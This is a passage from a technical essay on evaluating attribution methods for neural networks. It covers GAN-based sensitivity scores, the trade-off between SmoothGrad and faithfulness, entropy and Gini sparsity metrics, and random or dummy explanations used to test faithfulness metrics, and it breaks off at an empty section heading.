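Kiourti and colleagues look for better neighbours by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images from random numbers, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of that image, so the generator learns to produce near-copies. One extra term in the generator's training objective concerns the logit, and another keeps the predicted class the same.

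They tested the score on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one network properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the data. The two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% accurate on the X-rays. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity score ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the undertrained one. On the X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the well-trained network but last for the undertrained one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

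Kiourti and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that their score measures the attribution method and not the network. The evidence is weak because C would also rank first for every network. The scale of the attributions could also produce a consistent order, since the score as defined doesn't normalize them. It's also not obvious that the order should be the same for every network, since a method may work well on one and badly on another.

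There are also problems with how the neighbours are chosen:

- **The limit on the logit is loose.** In their example images $\delta$ is 5, and they deliberately set it high. In a two-class model, a fall of 5 in one logit could take the probability from 0.998 to 0.73. With a limit this wide, the requirement to keep the same class probably does most of the work, and that is the requirement they set out to improve on.
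- **The training objective doesn't match the definition.** As printed, the logit term penalizes the generator when the logit falls by less than $\delta$, and is zero when it falls by $\delta$ or more. This pushes neighbours away from the original score. It may be a misprint, since their plots show gaps of up to $\delta$.
- **Only one logit counts.** The other classes' logits can move freely, so log-odds would be a better choice here too.
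- **Equal scores can still hide different reasons**, as with the two applications that both scored 6.

Training the GAN takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for an X-ray, so 500 X-rays take 25 hours. The evaluator has to repeat the training for each network, though all the attribution methods can share the neighbours. A faster way to apply the same idea is to draw ordinary noisy copies, keep those whose log-odds stay within a narrow limit, and report the share kept. If almost none are kept, the noise is too strong for this model.

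### Does smoothing make explanations less faithful?

If a model's gradient changes sharply between nearby inputs, averaging it over those inputs, as SmoothGrad does, makes explanations more stable. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes them less faithful.

Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can improve both. They prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around the input. For infidelity they prove a conditional bound:

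$$\text{INFD}_{\text{smoothed}} \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD nearby}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to the test's perturbations varies little between neighbouring inputs, compared with the errors of the explanations. $C_2$ is small if those errors have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. If $C_2$ is 0.5 and $C_1$ is 0.01, the factor is 0.63, so smoothing is guaranteed to bring infidelity below the nearby average. If $C_1$ is 0.09 instead, the factor is 1.25 and the bound no longer guarantees this. The bound only makes sense for $C_1$ below 1/4, which is stricter than the condition printed in the theorem.

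Their experiments, averaged over 50 images, mostly agree. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients without the input multiplication, MNIST | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient × image, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
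| Gradient × image, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

On ImageNet, the gain is almost entirely in stability. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. So past some point, more smoothing only makes the explanation more like C.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, whatever the model. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods.

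The two sides measure faithfulness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric is equivalent to gradient matching if the perturbations are Gaussian and the evaluator uses Euclidean distance. Gradient matching measures how far an explanation is from the plain gradient, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition and smoothing can't improve it. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity test makes large changes to the input, such as blanking out squares of an image, and the plain gradient can be poor at predicting how those changes affect the model's output.

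The model from the previous section whose gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows how both sides can be right. Its score is roughly the average of its two features, but it rises in narrow strips, and within each strip only one of the features matters. At (20, 11.9) the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose we raise the second feature:

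| Second feature rises by | Actual rise in score | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of the tiny change, and the smoothed gradient correctly predicts the effect of the large one. Smoothing works for the large change because the gradient (1, 0) predicts a rise of 0, which is too low, and (0, 1) predicts a rise of 4, which is too high, and averaging them cancels the errors. Smoothing would have no effect in the four-feature model because that model's gradient changes at a constant rate, so averaging it equally in every direction gives the gradient at the centre.

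SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different model, one that averages the original model's score over noisy copies of the input. In *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) criticize smoothing because such methods explain a surrogate and lose faithfulness to the original network. If a developer deploys the averaged model, the smoothed gradient is faithful to the model in use.

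Other results fit this reading. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) finds that stronger smoothing lowers fidelity, measured by how closely the explanation matches the plain gradient. The stability gained is to randomness in training, not to input changes. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a smoothing method slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some explanations but raised scores measured under noise, which reflect the model's behaviour across a neighbourhood of the input.

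Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, provide evidence that common methods can often be improved in both stability and faithfulness. On a ResNet-18, SmoothGrad had lower average sensitivity than gradient × input (0.779 against 0.956) and lower infidelity (2.916 against 3.587). Their own method averages several explanations, using weights that optimize a chosen metric, and here a trade-off did appear. Weights chosen for stability gave an infidelity of 2.956, while weights chosen for low infidelity gave 2.595. In a separate comparison using other base methods, the weights chosen for stability had the lower sensitivity (0.410 against 0.471).

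Changing the model is an alternative to smoothing the explanation. Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of explanations depends on that of the model, so making a model robust also makes its explanations robust. Yeh and colleagues tested this on MNIST with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The max-sensitivity of gradient × image fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly because the robust network's score changes less, which makes all the errors smaller. The benefit may not extend to harder problems. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found more robust attributions for adversarially trained models on smaller datasets, but not on larger ones.

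How much to smooth an explanation depends on its purpose. In user studies cited by Tadesse and colleagues, people were better at auditing a model for compliance when they had faithful explanations, and better at predicting what it would do in other cases when they had robust ones.

### Checks to run beside a sensitivity score

The evaluator should report how much the model's output changes on the same neighbours, giving the share discarded because the predicted class changed and the typical change in log-odds among the rest. If the explanation changes a lot only where the log-odds also change a lot, the model is more likely to be the cause.

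Yeh and colleagues make this comparison more precise. They prove that if two neighbouring inputs undergo the same large perturbation, and the explanations' predictions of its effect differ by much more than the model's actual responses, at least one explanation must be wrong. In the model with strips, the gradient at (20, 11.9) predicts that raising the second feature by 4 adds nothing to the score, while the gradient at (20, 12.1) predicts that it adds 4. The model's scores at the two inputs differ by only 0.1 both before and after the change, so the actual effects differ by at most 0.2. The two prediction errors therefore differ by at least 3.8, and one of them must be at least 1.9. The score actually rises by 2 at both inputs, so both predictions are off by 2.

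A more direct check is to test the old explanation at the new input. If the new explanation predicts the model's behaviour there better than the old one does, it had a reason to change. The table gives the squared error of each for two cases, averaged over single removals in the first and for a rise of 4 in the second feature in the other:

| | Old explanation at the new input | New explanation at the new input |
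|---|---|---|
| Four-feature model, feature 3 switched off, single-removal drops | 2 | 0 |
| Model with strips, second feature moves from 11.9 to 12.1, gradient | 4 | 4 |

The explanation needed to change in the first case, but in the second it changed completely without becoming more accurate. Here too, the perturbations have to match what the explanation is meant to describe, because for a tiny increase in the input the new gradient would be exact and the old one wrong.

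The evaluator also needs a control explanation that is the same for every image, such as the average of a method's heatmaps over the whole dataset. This average has a sensitivity of zero, and on photographs it may do reasonably well on deletion because the main object is often near the centre. If a method's individual heatmaps are no more faithful than their average, its low sensitivity is not much of an advantage.

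Finally, the evaluator can find small input changes that alter the model's output a lot and check that the explanation changes more for these than for small changes that barely affect the output. C fails this check because its explanation doesn't change in either case. Heavy smoothing can also make a method fail, even if its heatmaps still look detailed.

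## Measuring sparsity and judging whether it is deserved

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use loan approval to show why people want sparse explanations. Customers, data scientists and regulators all want the reason for a decision in simple terms, so features that barely matter should get attributions close to zero.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez give generality as another reason. If a few features are enough to determine the prediction, the explanation also applies to every other input that shares them. In the four-feature model, any input with features 1 and 2 at 1 scores between 6 and 8, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other two take.

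But an explanation can also be short because it omits features that the model relies on. Most sparsity metrics reward that too, so the evaluator has to find out why the explanation is sparse.

### Four formulas

Three common metrics need only the attribution. They start from each feature's share of the total, using absolute values so that negative contributions count as well:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

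The simplest is a threshold count, the number of features whose share exceeds some $\epsilon$:

$$\text{count} = |\{i : p_i > \epsilon\}|$$

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, divides this count by the number of features. With $\epsilon = 0$, the count is the number of non-zero attributions, which is often useless. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used three gradient-based methods to explain the classification of a 25-word news excerpt, each method gave all 25 words a non-zero value.

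Bhatt and colleagues avoid the threshold by using the entropy of the shares as their complexity score:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the credit and $\ln n$ if all $n$ features have equal shares. For A, (4, 2, 1, 1), the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 1.21. Raising $e$ to that power gives 3.4, so A is about as spread out as an explanation with 3.4 equally important features.

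Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They chose it because Hurley and Rickard's 2009 comparison of sparsity measures had found that it has several desirable properties. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, a guide for climate scientists, give a formula for it. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

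$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,|a|_{(i)}}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a|_{(i)}}$$

For A, the sorted values are 1, 1, 2 and 4, and their multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The index is therefore (−3 − 1 + 2 + 12) / (4 × 8) = 0.31. A higher index means a sparser explanation, and the maximum is $1 - 1/n$, or 0.75 for four features.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's effective complexity is different because it runs the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that nearly fixes the prediction:

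$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x),\ f(x_{S_k}, X_{\bar{S}_k})\right)\right] < \epsilon\right\}$$

Here the $k$ highest-ranked features $S_k$ keep their values, the others take random values $X_{\bar{S}_k}$, and $\ell$ measures how far the output moves. To keep the example simple, we set the absent features to zero and require the score to stay within 2.5 of its full value, 8. A's top feature alone gives 4, which is too low. Adding feature 2 gives 6, so A needs two features. B, (8, 0, 0, 0), also needs two if we break the tie by adding feature 2 next. E, (0, 0, 0, 8), ranks feature 4 first, which gives 0 alone. If we then add features 3, 2 and 1 in that order, the score rises to 2, 4 and 8, so E needs all four.

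The table gives all four metrics for the five attributions, with effective complexity averaged over every way of breaking ties:

| | Shares above 0.15 (low) | Entropy (low) | Gini (high) | Effective complexity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 2 |
| B (8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| C (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 3.08 |
| D (4, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
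| E (0, 0, 0, 8) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.33 |

### Sparse but wrong

As expected, the first three metrics give E the same perfect score as B, although E identifies the wrong feature. E ranks last on effective complexity, behind C, whose score of 3.08 is what a random feature order gets. But like the deletion tests, effective complexity uses only the order of the features, so B and D get the same score.

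Sparsity scores don't depend on the model, which matters most when someone uses them to choose or build explanations. Bhatt and colleagues propose combining several explanations into one, but note that a plain average can be more complex than any of them. For example, B and E each have an entropy of 0, while their average, (4, 0, 0, 4), has an entropy of 0.69. Bhatt and colleagues instead search between the candidates for a combination at least as simple as the simplest candidate. For B and E, the only such combinations are B and E themselves, and entropy gives no reason to prefer B.

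A baseline can also create sparsity by hiding a feature. If we move feature 1's baseline from 0 to 1 and leave the others at 0, Integrated Gradients returns (0, 2, 1, 1), because feature 1 no longer differs from its baseline. The Gini index rises from 0.31 to 0.38 and the entropy falls to 1.04. The explanation looks sparser because it has lost the feature that accounts for half of the original score. *GANMEX* suggests that this may also happen in real image networks, where Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline was about as sparse as the best methods, possibly in part because it wrongly hid key features.

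Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows a similar pattern in two studies. In the large LATEC benchmark (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, 2024), LRP was the sparsest of 17 methods on images but ranked 11th or lower on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues attribute this to LRP concentrating on a very small set of pixels and leaving out important ones. Bommer and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict the decade of a temperature map and found that one variant of LRP gave less complex and more robust explanations than other methods, but less faithful ones.

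Sparsity can also have a better cause: the model itself relies on fewer features. Chalasani and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that adversarial training of one-layer models such as logistic regression shrinks the weights of weakly predictive features more than ordinary training does. In these models, a feature's Integrated Gradients value is proportional to its weight times its change from the baseline, so the explanation becomes sparser because the model's weights have shrunk.

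They found the same effect in deep networks. Adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. A standard penalty on large weights raised the index by only 0.004 and 0.022. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so we can't be sure that these networks use fewer pixels. Deletion tests on a network trained with and without adversarial training would help settle that.

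The data can make explanations sparse too. Most of an MNIST image is black, and many attribution methods give a black pixel exactly zero when the baseline is black. Chalasani and colleagues noticed that even ordinary networks had high Gini values on such data, so they reported the improvement over an ordinary network instead of the raw value.

### When the model uses many features

A low sparsity score may accurately describe a model that uses many features. For tabular data, the evaluator can check how many features the model uses. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts a feature as used if changing it alone can change the prediction for at least one input. By this definition, the four-feature model uses all four, so B's sparsity comes from leaving out three of them.

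The number of features a model uses is only an upper limit for a single prediction. A decision tree might use 50 features overall but check only five of them for a particular applicant. An explanation that gives non-zero values to more features than the model uses must include irrelevant ones. An explanation with fewer may be correct, but the evaluator should check what it left out.

In images, the size of the object affects the sparsity score. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers that label land use in images taken from above. A class like forest or farmland can fill the whole image, with evidence for it throughout. LRP distributes a fixed total across the pixels, so a large area gets less per pixel. In one image, the classifier gave farmland and urban land similar scores, but the highest pixel values were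 about 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for the much smaller urban area.

Klotz and colleagues compare two explanations of an image that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, highlighted the forest evenly and got a sparseness score of 0.08. LRP highlighted one small area and got 0.47. They consider the LRP map compact but misleading, and the occlusion map easy to understand even though it marks most of the image.

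The example shows convincingly that a map can cover many pixels and still be easy to read, since "the forest" is a simple idea. It's less convincing about which map is faithful. Klotz and colleagues call the LRP map misleading because forest covers nearly the whole image, but that describes the image, not the classifier. If the same evidence repeats across the image, a small patch may be enough for the label, and the network may have relied on one. Inserting each map's top pixels into a neutral image would test faithfulness better than either sparsity score.

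### Scores that depend on the number of features

The range of entropy depends on the number of features in the dataset, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) points out. C's entropy of 1.39 is the worst possible for four features. With 100 features, the worst is 4.61, and 1.39 would mean that the explanation concentrates on only a few of them.

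Saifullah and colleagues divide the entropy by $\ln n$ so that it always runs from 0 to 1. This makes datasets easier to compare, but the score then measures how selective the explanation is. An explanation that divides its weight equally among four features gets 0.30 if there are 100 features to choose from and 0.15 if there are 10,000, though the reader has four features to consider in both cases. The raw entropy is the better measure of the reader's effort.

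The Gini index has this problem in a stronger form. If we add 96 features that the model ignores and to which every explanation gives zero attribution, C's index rises from 0 to 0.96. A's becomes 0.97 and B's 0.99, so three very different explanations now look almost equally sparse.

Large differences in sparsity can also produce only small differences in entropy, because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Bommer and colleagues compared each method with a random explanation, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The methods scored close to 0 on entropy, but several scored clearly above 0 on the Gini index. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the natural variability of climate data, but the difference between the two formulas probably explains part of it.

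Their maps have 13,680 grid points, so the maximum entropy is 9.52, and a uniformly random explanation gets about 9.33. An explanation that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the map gets 7.22, which is only 0.23 on their scale. Its Gini index is 0.9, compared with about 0.33 for the random explanation, and this gives it 0.85 on the same scale. To avoid reading too much into either score, the evaluator can convert the entropy back into a number of features, which is 1,368 for the concentrated explanation and about 11,300 for the random one.

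### Thresholds and rescaling

The threshold count can change abruptly as the threshold changes. All of C's shares are 0.25, so C has four important features with a threshold of 0.2 and none with a threshold of 0.3. Effective complexity can jump in the same way as its tolerance changes. If we allow the score to fall by up to 4.5, A needs one feature. With a tolerance of 2.5 it needs two, and with 1.5 it needs all four, because features 3 and 4 contribute nothing until both are present. Reporting the number of features at several tolerances shows where these jumps occur.

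Rescaling can make an explanation look sparser without changing what it shows about the model. Multiplying all the attributions by the same number leaves their shares unchanged. But heatmap software often also subtracts the smallest value, so that the colours run from 0 to 1. This turns A into (1, 0.33, 0, 0), which doubles its Gini index to 0.63 and cuts its entropy from 1.21 to 0.56. Dropping negative values, as Grad-CAM does, can have a similar effect. The evaluator should therefore calculate sparsity from the original attributions, or at least treat every method's output the same way.

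### One feature stored twice

Suppose a dataset contains feature 1 twice, for example as income in dollars and income in thousands of dollars. One model might use only the first copy, and another might use both equally. They make the same prediction for every real applicant, but their Shapley values differ:

| | Shapley values | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one copy | (4, 0, 2, 1, 1) | 1.21 | 0.45 |
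| Uses both copies | (2, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 1.56 | 0.15 |

The second explanation is correct, and it looks more complex only because income appears twice. A reader might also conclude that income matters no more than feature 2, although the two copies of income together matter twice as much. Features that are closely correlated but not identical cause the same problems, though less exactly.

### Neighbouring pixels count as unrelated

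In LATEC, the sparsity metrics ranked Grad-CAM and attention maps among the more complex explanations. On images, Grad-CAM's average rank was 12th of 17. Klein and colleagues found this surprising because these maps look less noisy than most and seem to highlight clearer regions. They point out that all three metrics (entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity) treat each pixel as unrelated to its neighbours, which favours methods that pick out a few single pixels over those that mark a region. They suspect this bias mattered less on the small images for which the metrics were first proposed.

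For example, one heatmap of a 224 × 224 pixel image might mark a solid square of 48 × 48 pixels, and another might mark 500 single pixels scattered at random. The square contains 2,304 pixels, so its entropy is 7.74, while the scattered map's is 6.21. By this measure, the 500 dots are simpler than the square. Scattering the square's pixels over the image wouldn't change its score.

The three metrics hardly disagreed in LATEC, but they share the same assumption, so their agreement is no reason to trust them. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

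### Grouping features before scoring

Saifullah and colleagues calculate sparsity on units that people recognize. Their models process text, its position on the page and sometimes an image of the page, which together amount to hundreds of thousands of numbers. The researchers add up the attributions within each word and each image patch of 16 × 16 pixels, then scale the sums so that long words don't look important just because they consist of several tokens. Grouping the attributions saves computation and makes the comparison fairer to gradient methods, which produce a value for every pixel, whereas methods like LIME work with whole segments from the start.

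Grouping reverses the result for the two heatmaps. If the square lines up with the patches, it covers nine of the image's 196 patches and its entropy is 2.20. The 500 dots fall into about 180 patches and have an entropy of about 5.1. Grouping also solves the duplicated income problem, because adding the two copies gives (4, 2, 1, 1) for both models.

Grouping still gives nine patches in a block the same sparsity score as nine scattered over the image. Adding up signed values can also hide disagreement within a group. In some of Saifullah and colleagues' examples, Integrated Gradients gave a word a positive value for its text and a negative one for its layout, and these cancelled when the researchers combined them for display. The word then looks unimportant, although the model may have used both its text and its layout. Adding up absolute values would prevent this, but it would also make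 random noise in a large group look important.

Even on grouped features, the metrics that ignore the model measure something different from effective complexity. In *DocXEval*, the threshold count, entropy and the Gini index had pairwise rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlated only very weakly with entropy and the Gini index, and not at all with the threshold count. LATEC, by contrast, found close agreement. One possible reason is that some software computes "effective complexity" by counting attributions above a threshold, without running the model, so the evaluator should check the code.

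### Comparing explanations that are equally faithful

A more direct way to reward only deserved sparsity is to require a certain level of faithfulness first, and then ask which explanation reaches it with the fewest features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did this for their news excerpt. They kept the words that each method needed according to its effective complexity, replaced the rest with random words and checked how often the classifier still predicted the same topic:

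| | Words kept, out of 25 (low) | Same topic predicted (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 17 | 77% |
| Gradient × input | 13 | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 76% |

The three explanations preserve the prediction about equally well, so the sparsity of Integrated Gradients, which needs only six words, is deserved. This result comes from a single excerpt and applies to the words as a group, not to their individual values. Gradient × input had the higher monotonicity correlation (0.35 against 0.20), so its values were a somewhat better guide to how much each word mattered alone.

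The number of features needed is easier to judge when compared with the average number needed in a random order and the smallest possible number. In the four-feature model with a tolerance of 2.5, the random-order average is 3.08 and the minimum is 2, so A's two features can't be improved on. With many features, finding the minimum takes too long, but the random-order comparison is always available.

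Sometimes an explanation's use determines its length. A lender that always gives four reasons for refusing a loan gains nothing from a sparsity score and should instead compare the possible sets of four reasons by their faithfulness.

Sparsity and faithfulness don't have to conflict. In *DocXEval*, occlusion was among the best methods on both. Some of its advantage on faithfulness may come from the set-up, since the tests removed the same words and patches as the attribution methods did and replaced them with the same values.

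### Asking people

Whether an explanation is simple enough depends on its readers. Klein and colleagues recommend either developing new complexity metrics or going back to careful user studies. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez see the metrics as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, because testing all of them would be slow and expensive.

Such a study needs a task with a correct answer that depends on the model. If participants only rate how clear an explanation is, they will rate E as highly as B, because both point to a single feature. If they instead have to predict the score after feature 1 is removed, readers of E will quickly and wrongly answer that it doesn't change. Readers of B will expect it to fall to 0 when it actually falls to 4, and readers of A will answer correctly. Recording how long each answer takes would then show how much effort the extra numbers in A require.

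## Checking whether a metric can tell good explanations from bad ones

We know that E, (0, 0, 0, 8), is a worse explanation than A, (4, 2, 1, 1), because we know the four-feature model's formula. With a real network, the evaluator can't look up whether a metric's ranking of attribution methods is right. But it's easy to deliberately produce bad explanations, and a faithfulness metric that rates them highly is flawed.

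### Explanations with no information about the model

The simplest bad explanation is a list of random numbers. A random control showed, for instance, that black patches made the deletion test on breast scans useless. For metrics that use the attribution values, the scale of the random numbers also matters. In our example, four random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average infidelity of 4.83 on single removals. B, (8, 0, 0, 0), scores worse, at 7, even though it correctly identifies the most important feature. Shuffling B's own values among the features is a fairer control because it keeps the scale the same. The shuffled versions average 13, so B does much better than chance.

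Stassin and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on three dummy heatmaps: random values, a Sobel filter (which marks the edges in an image without using the network) and a fixed blob in the centre. They expected every metric to rank all three near the bottom, but none did so on every network and dataset they tried. For instance, pixel flipping gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50, and one monotonicity metric ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

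These results are worrying for the random map, but less so for the other two. Those two contain no information about the model, but they can still point to pixels that the network really uses, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and objects have edges.

The right score for a dummy also depends on what the metric measures. The blob never changes, so its perfect score on max-sensitivity is correct. Stassin and colleagues were surprised that the local Lipschitz estimate rated the Sobel filter among the best methods, since small changes to an image can create new edges. They therefore prefer max-sensitivity or average sensitivity. But an edge filter may well change more smoothly than a network's gradient does, in which case the high rating is correct.

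An edge detector also did well in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which scored it alongside four attribution methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It got the best score when the least important pixels were removed first. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. A random order wouldn't have revealed this weakness in the metric, so it's worth including at least one dummy explanation that looks like a real heatmap.

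In their 2026 tests of SHAP and LIME, Spieker and colleagues also computed every metric for random attributions. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the effect of perturbing that feature was 0.29 to 0.71, compared with about 0 for random attributions. Another test took pairs of models whose explanations named different top features and checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. SHAP's explanations failed this test in 66% to 76% of cases, close to the rate for random attributions. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken the 24% to 34% of cases that passed as partial success.

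Random controls can also be too easy to beat. Spieker and colleagues counted how often perturbing a supposedly irrelevant feature changed the prediction or the explanation, and random attributions failed every time. This is probably because a random attribution changes with each recalculation, regardless of the prediction.

### How often a real explanation beats a random one

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned the random control into a score for the metric itself. The diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is

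$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

the probability that $F$ gives explanation $u$ a better score than $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. To estimate it, they needed pairs in which they could be fairly sure which explanation was better:

1. Draw a random text from the test set.
2. Explain the prediction with a randomly chosen method, such as LIME, Integrated Gradients or leaving out one word at a time.
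3. Give every word a random number between 0 and 1 as the rival explanation.
4. Score both with the metric.
5. Repeat 8,000 times and report how often the real explanation won.

They did this for three datasets and two text classifiers, BERT (a transformer from 2018) and a small convolutional network (CNN). The last column gives the average number of times the classifier has to run to score one explanation.

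| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

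Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they combine the highest diagnosticity with few model runs.

The last row scores far below guessing because ties count as failures. Removing a single word rarely changes the predicted class, so the real and the random explanation usually get the same score. Ties also lower the results in the four-feature model. On the deletion test, A beats 20 of the 24 random orders and ties with the other four, so the diagnosticity is 83%. On comprehensiveness with two features, A beats only three of the six possible pairs and ties with the rest, which gives 50%. Neither metric ranks a random explanation above A. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would keep ties from being mistaken for losses.

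A bigger difficulty is the assumption that the real explanation is better than the random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so a diagnosticity of 77% might come from an imperfect metric and good explanations, or from a perfect metric and attribution methods that do worse than random 23% of the time. If someone used an explanation like E as the "real" one, a metric would score lower for correctly rating it below a random one.

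The estimate also depends on the study's set-up. When Zhao and Aletras tested their gentler form of deletion, the ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored only 39.4% and 34.9%, although two of their four datasets and one of their models were the same. They used mostly different attribution methods, which did not include LIME or leaving out words, and they set negative changes in probability to zero, which creates more ties. Either difference could explain part of the gap. The percentage means little by itself, but diagnosticity still seems useful for comparing metrics on the same pairs, since the gentler versions scored higher in the same set-up.

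### Repeating the test on other images

If a metric samples random subsets or perturbations, the evaluator should first rerun it with a new seed on the same explanations. If two methods swap ranks, the metric needs more samples.

The next step is to see whether the ranking holds from one image to another. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic for this from psychological testing, where it measures whether several raters agree. Each image acts as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and Krippendorff's alpha is

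$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, it is practically the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. For three methods, two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours have a correlation of 0.5.

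For their four attribution methods, without the edge detector, Tomsett and colleagues found:

| Metric | Average colour as the fill | Random colours as the fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 100 pixels, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Removing 100 pixels, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel removals | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable. Adding the edge detector raised the highest alpha to 0.48, because the detector consistently did badly when the most important pixels were removed first. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and including an obviously poor one can make a metric look more reliable.

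Tomsett and colleagues conclude that these metrics won't rank methods consistently on new images. This is a much bigger problem for someone who wants the best explanation for one particular image than for someone choosing a method for general use, since averages over 10,000 images had very narrow margins of error.

A low alpha also doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. The quality of the explanations may differ between images, and a good metric would then rank the methods differently from image to image. For example, when the least important pixels were removed first, SHAP and gradient × input did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less.

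Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different metrics agree about which images a method explains well. Two versions of the test that removes the most important pixels first, which fill in the removed pixels differently, had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 with each other. That test's correlations with the single-pixel correlation metric were only 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues infer that the metrics don't measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues expect metrics that test different claims to rank explanations differently, so the disagreement doesn't mean that one of the metrics is broken.

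Gevaert and colleagues later applied a similar analysis to eight datasets and found that results from one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the network differently to raise alpha. That helps a developer who is still training the network, but it doesn't make the metric more reliable for a network already in use.

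### Changing the settings

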